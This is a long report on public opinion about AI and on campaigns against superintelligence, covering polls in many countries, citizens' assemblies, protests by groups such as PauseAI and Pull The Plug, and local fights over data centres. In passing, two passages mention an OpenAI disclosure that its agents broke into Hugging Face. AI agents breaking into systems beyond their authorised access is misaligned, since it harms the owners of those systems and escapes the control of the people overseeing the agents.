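Expectations about job opportunities changed most. The share of people who feared for their own jobs hardly changed between May 2023 and April 2025, then rose by nine points in less than a year. In Gallup's polls, opinion on jobs followed the same pattern as opinion on harm. It improved slightly until 2025, and then the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 13 points in one year. Pew also found an increase, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, again largest among the young.

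Two things count against expected job losses as the only cause. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses between 2024 and 2026, yet their general concern about AI fell by nine points. People who have turned against AI for another reason may also answer every question about it more gloomily, including the one about jobs.

Little evidence suggests that people turned against AI because the products disappointed them. Trust in AI's information barely changed between the two Quinnipiac polls, while many more people tried the tools. Gallup found that people's opinion of AI's abilities improved between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. This may have added to people's fears, because a more capable AI could more plausibly replace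 a worker.

Distrust of technology companies explains why opinion is negative better than it explains why opinion changed. In Pew's surveys, 59 percent of adults lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026. But distrust grew among Democrats and young adults, the groups whose general concern about AI also grew.

Young adults tend to lean Democratic, so a young Democrat who became more worried in 2025 counts towards both trends. The published results don't break age groups down by party, so they can't show whether young Republicans or older Democrats changed as well. They also can't show whether people began to fear for their jobs before or after they lost trust in the companies, because pollsters ask these questions only about once a year and report group averages. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help establish the order, but working out which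 news or arguments changed their minds would take experiments.

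## Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries where pollsters have asked. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center put its question about excitement and concern to adults in 25 countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent more excited than concerned. In the United States the figures were 50 and 10 percent. Concerned people thus outnumbered excited people by about two to one in the typical country and by five to one in the United States. (The median is the result for the middle country, so Greece counts as much as India.)

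About half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also more concerned than excited about AI. South Korea had the lowest share, 16 percent, but most South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, so few were mainly excited. The mainly excited were not the largest group in any country surveyed.

Pew Research Center used random samples everywhere, but its survey methods differed. Americans and Australians mostly answered online, while people elsewhere spoke to an interviewer by phone or at home. Some people give more negative answers online than to an interviewer, which may have slightly widened the American lead in concern. The difference in method can't explain the whole lead, because Italians and Greeks answered by phone, Brazilians answered face to face, and all three were about as concerned as Americans.

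Many respondents knew little about AI. Pew Research Center found that a median of 34 percent had heard or read a lot about it, 47 percent had heard a little and 14 percent had heard nothing. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. People who have barely heard of AI may change their opinions quickly once it reaches their workplace.

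### Excited and nervous at once

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a larger annual survey by the French polling company Ipsos, covers 32 countries and reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common. This looks more cheerful than Pew's result, but the questions differ. Pew's respondents had to say which feeling was stronger or that the two were equal, while Ipsos asks about each feeling separately, so the same person can report both.

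Many young people are evidently both excited and nervous about AI. On average across 32 countries, 56 percent of people under 35 were excited and 52 percent were nervous, according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). These shares add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent must have been both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Under-35s were the most excited and the most nervous age group. Young Americans, by contrast, have mainly become more negative.

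Ipsos found that attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have not changed much since. Pew's surveys of Americans show the same pattern, so the first change is less likely to have come from something specific to American politics. The more recent turn against AI among young Americans may have domestic causes, since Ipsos describes no similar change worldwide.

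The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, draws on polling by Ipsos, Pew and several other pollsters. It describes nervousness about AI as growing, which is hard to reconcile with Ipsos' description of opinion as stable unless the growth is small. It also reports that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though people who think so can still be more concerned than excited.

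Companies that sell AI also pay for international polls. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google and found that respondents were excited about many uses of AI and preferred advancing fields through AI to protecting the industries it affects. That choice offered no suitable answer for people who accept the loss of some industries but fear losing control of the technology. The results are useful evidence of how people weigh innovation against disruption to existing businesses, but they provide very little evidence about views on safety.

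### Why some countries are more optimistic

People in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical.

Trust in government is the best supported of the usual explanations. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece, which was also one of the most worried countries. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their government to do this and 47 percent did not. People may plausibly worry less about a powerful technology if they expect someone competent to restrain it. But liking AI could instead make people more relaxed about who regulates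 it. Some people also give favourable answers to almost any question, and if they are more common in some countries, those countries will show both higher trust and higher optimism.

Economic growth is another plausible reason. People whose incomes have risen fast alongside new technology have reason to expect to gain from the next one, while workers in a rich country with stagnant wages may expect to lose. Pew's results fit this explanation only loosely, since South Korea is rich but had the lowest concern of all, and Brazil is much poorer but had some of the highest. South Koreans may have a more direct economic reason to welcome AI, because their country exports the memory chips that AI data centres need.

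Experience of AI explains less of the difference between countries. Japanese, German and French adults were about as likely as Americans to have heard a lot about AI, but less likely to be mainly concerned. Use is also too widespread to distinguish optimistic countries from pessimistic ones. In Google's survey, more than half of respondents in 20 of the 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year. Americans' approval of AI has fallen as their use of it has risen, so familiarity alone is unlikely to raise approval in other countries.

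### China

Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, but Ipsos's 2024 survey did. In the Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Some of that gap surely reflects a real difference in opinion. China's government promotes AI as a source of national strength, and most Chinese adults have seen living standards rise in their lifetimes.

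The size of the gap is much less certain. Ipsos interviews people online and warns that in many developing countries its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population. A software tester in Shenzhen is easier to reach online than an elderly farmer in Gansu. Weighting by age and sex can't correct for this when the panel includes hardly any people like the farmer.

Under censorship, respondents who doubt that a survey is anonymous may also give the answer they think the authorities want. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, in which they show half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Comparing that share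 with the answers to a direct question shows how many people are hiding their views. People have little reason to hide their opinion of a translation app, so the figure for AI products may be fairly accurate. Answers about whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI deserve more suspicion.

Censorship also shapes the opinions themselves, which a list experiment can't correct for. People who have seen little criticism of a national technology programme can sincerely approve of it. Their answers accurately reflect what they think, but are a poor guide to what they would think after an open debate like the one in the United States.

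American officials often cite China as a reason not to slow down, so opinion about China matters too. Pew found that a median of 27 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 37 percent trusted the United States and 53 percent trusted the European Union. Most people in the typical country evidently don't see American leadership as a guarantee of safety, even if they prefer it to Chinese leadership.

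### Britain

British polling comes closest to the American surveys on superintelligence. In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults on AI laws for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence. TIME reported that 60 percent favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and that 87 percent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Only 9 percent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

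The client had an interest in the result, since ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* tells visitors that experts rank the extinction risk from AI with nuclear war and asks them to support a ban. At least 47 percent of respondents must have supported both the safety law and the ban, because the two results, 87 and 60 percent, add up to 147. These people might be content with the safety law alone if they had to pick one, as many American voters were in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The British 60 percent is therefore best compared with the 58 percent of American voters who opposed companies building superintelligence, although the British poll dates from well before the events of 2026.

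On that comparison, Britons were about as hostile to superintelligence as Americans, but their government has not moved towards a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government called the ban the wrong approach.

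In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 60 percent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into the government's decisions on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The university also held an event where 99 people with a professional or other stake in AI proposed a permanent citizens' assembly. They were not a sample of the public, so their proposal is evidence only of what people with a stake in AI want.

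### The citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. Unlike a poll, which records what people think now, an assembly can show what a similar group would think after several days of study.

Pull The Plug, a British campaign group, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and be bound by their decisions. Campaigners in London planned to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI on 5 December 2026, at a meeting after a march that drew hundreds of people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Pull The Plug's announcement, *Let People Control AI*, refers to "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI" and to a "democratic people's mandate", but does not name the organiser or give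 any of the recommendations.

The organiser was probably the House of the People, which has held an "AI Sitting". Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025) describes it as an initiative of the activist group Assemble. The clearest account of its procedure comes from its first sitting, in July 2025, on wealth, politics, the environment and war. More than 1,000 people applied and 85 took part. According to House of the People's *The People's Charter*, they discussed proposals from 75 local assemblies on the first day, heard from scientists, economists and historians on the second, and challenged one another's ideas and voted on the third.

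Anyone in the UK can enter the House of the People lottery, and the organisers weight the draw by age, region, gender, income, ethnicity and disability. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says ordinary assemblies end with a similar step, in which organisers pick a balanced group from those who have opted in. If organisers invite households picked at random, the volunteers at least come from a cross-section of the country, but with open applications most will be people who had already heard of the House of the People, and many of those will share its politics. The lottery therefore has the same weakness as an opt-in panel, and the organisers do not list political views among the traits they balance.

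The votes at the first sitting suggest that the recruitment method matters. More than 85 percent of members agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel. Persuasive experts or like-minded members could explain such strong agreement on contested questions, but it would be surprising from a true cross-section of Britain. If the organisers recruited the AI sitting in the same way, its recommendations are better evidence of what engaged critics of AI companies want than of what the British public wants.

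Other assemblies on AI have been smaller and more conventional. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from a Swiss technical university, combined a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with discussions among 40 randomly selected citizens, who made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. During the first international AI safety summit in 2023, a panel of people from across England spent a week studying AI. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that they asked for a global governing body that would include citizens as well as experts and governments. Both groups wanted much stronger public control over AI. The proposals their organisers put first dealt with how to govern AI and did not include a ban on developing it.

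In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would answer Karpf's complaint that the industry should not police itself. However, the difficulties of polling in China would be greater in such an assembly, because members from authoritarian countries would have to speak freely in front of others and then return home.

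### How far American results apply elsewhere

The claim in American news reports that "the public" fears AI holds for much of the world only in a weaker form. Concern is more common than excitement in the typical country Pew surveyed, but in most of those countries people who are mainly concerned are a minority. Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece match the United States most closely, while South Korea and much of Southeast Asia match it poorly.

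Opposition to superintelligence is harder to compare across countries, because the international questions on excitement, concern and nervousness are about AI in everyday life or in products. Someone in Seoul can be relaxed about AI in a phone and still not want a company to build a system that no one can control. The British poll found a majority against smarter-than-human AI, but that result can't be assumed to hold in Indonesia or Nigeria. For an international halt, the most important missing figure is the level of opposition in China. Even a well-designed survey might not measure it accurately, because respondents might not feel free to oppose a technology that their government has made a national goal.

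## How campaigns against superintelligence organise

An international halt would need the support of governments, and campaigners have been trying to win it since 2023. They collect signatures, lobby legislators, march, block office doors and walk out of lectures. Signing a petition takes a minute, while blocking an office can lead to arrest, so a blockade by a few dozen people may show more commitment than a petition with thousands of signatures.

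### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

The text does not specify how many scientists could dissent from a consensus, or whether public buy-in from Americans would be enough if Indians and Brazilians refused. This vagueness makes it easier to sign. People who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once it is safe can both agree to the sentence, although they chose different answers in Bryson Gillette's survey that autumn. Public buy-in may also be harder to win than it looks. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe,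 the prohibition would stay until the public wanted it, and a year later most Americans surveyed by Blue Rose Research said they did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI.

The institute's stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people who share a view know that others hold it too, and know that the others know this. A scientist or politician who fears looking eccentric may speak up after seeing who else has done so. Well-known names from opposing camps matter more for this purpose than the total number of names.

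The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They have agreed on very little beyond the sentence they signed, and Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about which agency should enforce a prohibition.

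The latest count is unclear. The total passed 100,000 within about a month, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters appears to give 134,015, but the statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The lower figure probably dates from the first weeks, though the institute also filters out spam and duplicates and may have removed some names. If 134,015 is right, there is about one signer for every 2,000 American adults, though people in any country could sign.

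No government has prohibited superintelligence since the statement appeared. Alex Sobel in London and Bernie Sanders in Washington proposed bans 11 months later. The statement may have made their proposals seem less eccentric, but OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face explains the timing at least as well.

### Lobbying by PauseAI and ControlAI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, putting his job as head of a software firm on hold. The group wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, supervised by an international agency similar to the one for nuclear energy. By late 2025 it had 15 national chapters. Most belong to a federation, while PauseAI US is fully independent.

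PauseAI is best known for protests, but its British branch also does a lot of lobbying in Parliament, as its director describes in *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026). In August 2025, more than 60 politicians signed the branch's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of breaking its safety commitments by not letting the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro.

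This is the closest the branch has come to a concrete result. PauseAI may well have contributed, since a letter from dozens of legislators is awkward for a company headquartered in London. But TIME had also reported the lapse, and the institute had its own reasons to ask for access, so the order of events doesn't show what made Google change course.

In December 2025 some of the same politicians spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The branch sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. In October it had held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about a Californian AI bill. A commenter under Miller's account, who wants donors to keep funding the branch, recalled him saying that the number of MPs who attended was closer to one or two than to dozens. The commenter also asked how many MPs had used the branch's speech notes. Without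 such figures, a list of events in Parliament is mostly evidence of the campaigners' effort.

Their current requests are much more modest than a global pause. They include an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would create a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways, and a law making developers liable for harm. Miller argues that such measures improve safety directly and build the branch's credibility with politicians. In the longer term he hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with about 20 in each constituency ready to email their MP and ask for a meeting. His model is the American sugar lobby, which can keep a legislator's phone line busy for weeks.

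ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligence, has used polls, advertising and direct contact with legislators. Before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, it published a YouGov poll in which 74 percent of Britons thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 percent endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023). Support for a ban was the same in ControlAI's YouGov poll of January 2025, so British opinion seems to have changed little.

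ControlAI briefs members of Parliament and asks them to support a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026, more than 70 asked the prime minister to support Sobel's ban, a stronger demand, and the government refused. The campaign has built a list of sympathetic legislators, which would be valuable if a government wanted to pass such a law, but it hasn't led to one yet.

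### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on human-level AI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices to press for one, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025, during the resulting court case, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had a subpoena delivered to Sam Altman while he was on stage at a public event. The blockades did not stop OpenAI's work, but the case brought the group more attention than a petition from so few people would have.

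Hunger strikers put pressure on companies without obstructing anyone. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company end its part in the AI race. Michaël Trazzi, who made the documentary that PauseAI UK later screened, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They made the narrower demand that Hassabis promise to stop releasing DeepMind's frontier models if the other companies also stopped. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, while Reichstadter continued for about a month.

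Neither company agreed. By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, according to PauseAI (2026). That is close to what the London strikers had asked for, but there is no evidence that they persuaded him. The promise is also easy to make while competitors show no sign of stopping.

Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its co-founders, late in 2025. One of the group's leaders said that Kirchner had punched him during a disagreement about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared days after the expulsion. Other members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack on the offices followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. The accounts of the punch and the possible threat to OpenAI come from members of Stop AI, not from police or court findings.

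Stop AI warned the company it was trying to shut down, which is good evidence that the group's remaining leaders did not want violence. Other groups state in advance that they reject it. Miller writes of PauseAI UK's "absolute commitment to non-violence", and Pull The Plug calls itself a non-violent grassroots movement. They have practical as well as moral reasons to avoid violence, since a campaign that depends on parents, nurses and churchgoers could lose most of them after a single attack.

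### The marches and the walkout of 2026

Organised protest grew during 2026, mostly because groups with different concerns began to work together. On 28 February, PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug marched through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had founded Pull The Plug a few months earlier. The two groups wanted chief executives to back a pause publicly. They also asked the British government for binding citizens' assemblies on AI, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

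Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* is the best account of the day. Its reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything". A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a complete ban. Many people talked about data centres and water. Hardly anyone the reporter asked had followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the organisers had reached people beyond the usual AI policy enthusiasts.

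Estimates of the crowd's size vary widely. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, and PauseAI's press release says "more than 300". Pull The Plug put the total at 500, but included everyone who came at any point in the day and to the discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's recollection, gives "thousands". That figure is very unlikely to be right, since the organisers had every reason to give a high number and still claimed far fewer.

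PauseAI UK protested again outside Downing Street on 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told the paper that only two people had attended the first British protest in 2023, and that after Coxon's warning "suddenly the message clicks". Coverage such as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) led with Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk. Campaigners had been giving similar warnings for three years, but the press gave the warnings more attention when they came from inside Anthropic.

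One of the organisers was Laiba Rehman, a student who had put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause extinction within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cries about it a few times a week. Most people who tell pollsters they are very concerned about human survival don't change their lives like this, and campaigns of this size depend heavily on the few who do.

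In the United States, a broader coalition of climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push for federal legislation. It called on people to walk out of work or class on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer organisation Public Citizen.

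Activists joined a nationwide "AI freeze" protest in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), but only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco. Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, and others did at Fordham University, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). The students talked about entry-level jobs, classmates who can no longer write an essay and a lack of regulation. If the average site drew between 25 and 50 people, the national total would have been between 1,250 and 2,500. This is a rough guess from two places, and a few large rallies could change it.

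Irreplaceable compares its campaign with the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. That movement had been organising locally for several years, while Irreplaceable was two months old. Still, with partners that include a national nurses' union and the Women's March, it should have been able to draw more people than fit on one pavement in the city where OpenAI is based. The partners may have lent their names without asking members to miss a day's work.

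Campaigners marched in several cities on 14 November, and PauseAI marched in London on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills puts turnout at the PauseAI march at around 1,000 and reports that the group called it its largest rally so far. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes "hundreds" of marchers, which is roughly consistent with Mills's figure if about 900 people attended.

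Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched along the same route on 5 December behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reports that hundreds of people demonstrated and that the Metropolitan Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered separate blocs for climate activists, anti-racists, LGBTQ+ people, trade unionists and students. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited churchgoers to join and cited Pope Leo's encyclical on AI.

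| Date and place | Organiser | Demand | Turnout and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | Chief executives to back a pause; binding citizens' assemblies | 300 at peak (Transformer); more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull The Plug, in Transformer); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| 20 October, 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules | About two dozen at OpenAI (KQED); dozens at SUNY Purchase (News 12) |
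| 21 November, London | PauseAI | Halt to advanced AI until safety measures and democratic controls are in place | Around 1,000 (PauseAI, in Mills); hundreds (Haberler) |
| 5 December, London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull The Plug | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI; controls on data centre growth | Hundreds (Mills) |

Miller expects much larger crowds. Early in 2026 he wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling roughly every seven months. The commenter under his post disputed this, because about half of the 300 people in February had come through Pull The Plug. The commenter counted only those who came for a pause, and got 20, 20, 40 and 150 people at four protests since late 2023. By that count, attendance doubled about every nine months on average, with nearly all the growth at the end.

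If 1,000 people came to the November march, it was ahead of Miller's forecast, because growing from 300 to 1,000 in nine months means doubling about every five months. If 600 came, attendance only doubled in those nine months. Even at Miller's original rate, the marches would take almost six years to grow from 1,000 people to the million that he hopes will force a prime minister to negotiate.

He does not expect steady growth to be enough, and thinks a serious but survivable AI disaster would bring people onto the streets. The Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation were a mild test of that idea. They brought tens of thousands of sign-ups and, two months later, at most about 1,000 marchers. Even if only 20,000 people signed up and every marcher was one of them, just one in 20 marched. Some of the others surely live too far from London, but most people who responded to the news seem to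 have done no more than fill in the online form.

### Where the partners disagree

PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug marched together in February but held separate London marches two weeks apart in the winter, along the same streets. Scheduling may explain the separate marches, since Transformer found both groups keen to cooperate. But their aims differ. PauseAI UK concentrates on human-level and superhuman AI because it considers extinction the most severe risk. Pull The Plug campaigns against misinformation, surveillance, unauthorised use of artists' work, environmental damage and AI's heavier effects on women and minorities.

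Lurken told Transformer that the two sets of concerns "don't have to be played out against each other", and marches can include both. Miller describes worries about jobs and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and also as "a good stepping stone" towards the risk of extinction. Some of his allies might find the second description condescending. In a single paragraph, Irreplaceable tells supporters that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and that they are already destroying jobs and wrecking the climate.

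A government that offered concessions would find it hard to satisfy both PauseAI and Pull The Plug. A pause on training new frontier models would give PauseAI what it wants, but existing models would still produce misinformation and use electricity. Stricter rules on copyright and surveillance would please Pull The Plug but do little to prevent superintelligence. The two groups could also disagree over citizens' assemblies, because an assembly with binding powers might decide, after hearing from experts, that companies should continue development.

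The groups also disagree about how long a halt should last. Under PauseAI's plan, superhuman AI would eventually be built. Once researchers have solved alignment, an international agency would control any such system before its release, and a large enough group of countries could veto the release. PauseAI UK expects the agency to use superhuman AI to enforce the agreement. Stop AI wants a ban on human-level AI, which would rule out superhuman AI too. Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence can hold either view. Irreplaceable's "freeze" seems to be a pause until the public and Congress have written rules, so a law could end it. PauseAI would also want evidence that the next systems are safe.

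Campaigners disagree most sharply about AI companies that talk about safety. PauseAI asks their chief executives for public support, and Irreplaceable quotes Dario Amodei and Altman on its website as evidence of the danger. In November 2026 another group of critics made Anthropic their main target as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and employees while racing to build AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes the same complaint in its title.

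The signers are an unusual mix. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement to speed up AI development, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company. Verdon presumably objects to Anthropic's wish for regulation, and Soares to its wish to build superintelligence. This coalition can damage a company's reputation, but its members could hardly agree on what the company should do instead.

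Critics of Anthropic can fairly point out that any company that warns of extinction while building stronger models benefits from its reputation for caution. But refusing all contact with such companies would greatly weaken the campaigns, because their most persuasive material in 2026 came from employees. PauseAI UK gained more supporters from one researcher's resignation than from three years of its own protests.

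### Who pays, and the charge that the protests are manufactured

Critics on the right and the left suspect that the protests are less spontaneous than they look. After a march past OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 September, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative American blog, described the participants as "a small but vocal contingent" and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. The T-shirts and robots show that someone planned and paid for the event, but that is true of nearly every trade union march and doesn't make the marchers insincere.

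The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of the AI safety movement, argues in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that Coxon's resignation became famous through what looks like a coordinated effort by people who share a set of futurist ideologies. This is plausible, since campaigners routinely plan publicity. Coordination would help explain how the posts reached such a large audience overnight, but it would not show that Coxon's account of the two companies was false.

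Little is publicly known about who pays for the street campaigns. PauseAI UK is the most open about its funding. All its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global had paid for everything up to early 2026. Global could keep paying only until the end of June, and Miller wrote at the time that the branch had no money after that and was looking for donors. He also wrote that only PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had ever received significant funding. A volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, started and funded PauseAI's conference in Brussels.

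Pull The Plug collects donations through a crowdfunding page, and it let people pay what they could for buses to its December march. Neither arrangement suggests a rich backer, although large donations could also come through the page. Irreplaceable was recruiting paid staff within months of its launch, so it must have had more substantial funding from somewhere.

The Future of Life Institute has far more money than any of them. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute paid for the 2025 survey, and without large donors there would probably be fewer polls, letters and advertisements against superintelligence, so part of the movement can fairly be called "donor-driven". But pollsters with no connection to the institute also find that most Americans want AI development to slow down,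 so donors can't have invented that opinion.

Miller told Foot it was "totally understandable" for people to suspect that the warnings were a marketing ploy. "I wish it was a hoax," he said, and pointed to the many leading scientists who accept the risk. That answers the charge that the danger is invented, but only greater openness about donors would answer the charge about money. The low turnout is some evidence against that charge, since a wealthy backer trying to fake a mass movement would probably have gathered more than two dozen people outside OpenAI.

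## Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have stopped dozens of building projects, while campaigners against superintelligence have yet to stop a company from training a model. Data centres hold the servers that train and run AI models and support much of the internet. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research body in New York, calls data centres with at least 5,000 servers hyperscale and notes that developers propose them more often as demand for AI grows.

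Companies can train AI models without local approval, but they need it to build data centres. A developer usually needs rezoning from the local council, electricity from a utility and water for cooling, and many also want tax relief. Elected councils and state regulators make most of these decisions, often at meetings where residents can speak, and a refusal at any stage can delay or end the project. The early dealings are less open. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some developers have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, which has led to calls for greater disclosure and, in some states, restrictions on such agreements.

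Electricity causes the most conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026) reports that American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that Pew Research Center cites a projection of a 133 percent increase by 2030. When a utility builds power lines and plants for customers this large, regulators have to decide how much of the cost households will pay.

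### From rezoning to referendum in Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the vote went ahead, and about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn each rezoning, according to Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums*.

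The vote still mattered after the deal collapsed, because the rezoning could have let another developer build there. It is unclear whether the petition caused the collapse. A pending referendum gives investors a good reason to look elsewhere, but such deals also fail for lack of electricity or money. The council had approved a rezoning that four in five voters rejected. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, also rejected their village's agreement for two data centres and a gas plant, by a similar margin.

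In Janesville, Wisconsin, Viridian Partners proposed an 800-megawatt data centre campus of 11 buildings on city-owned land where General Motors ran a car plant from 1919 to 2008. The campus would have cost about $8 billion and used nearly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A group called No Janesville Data Center organised an initiative to require voter approval for any project on the site costing more than $450 million (Ballotpedia, 2026). Voters passed the measure in November, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

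A local vote doesn't always stop construction. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but work on it began weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

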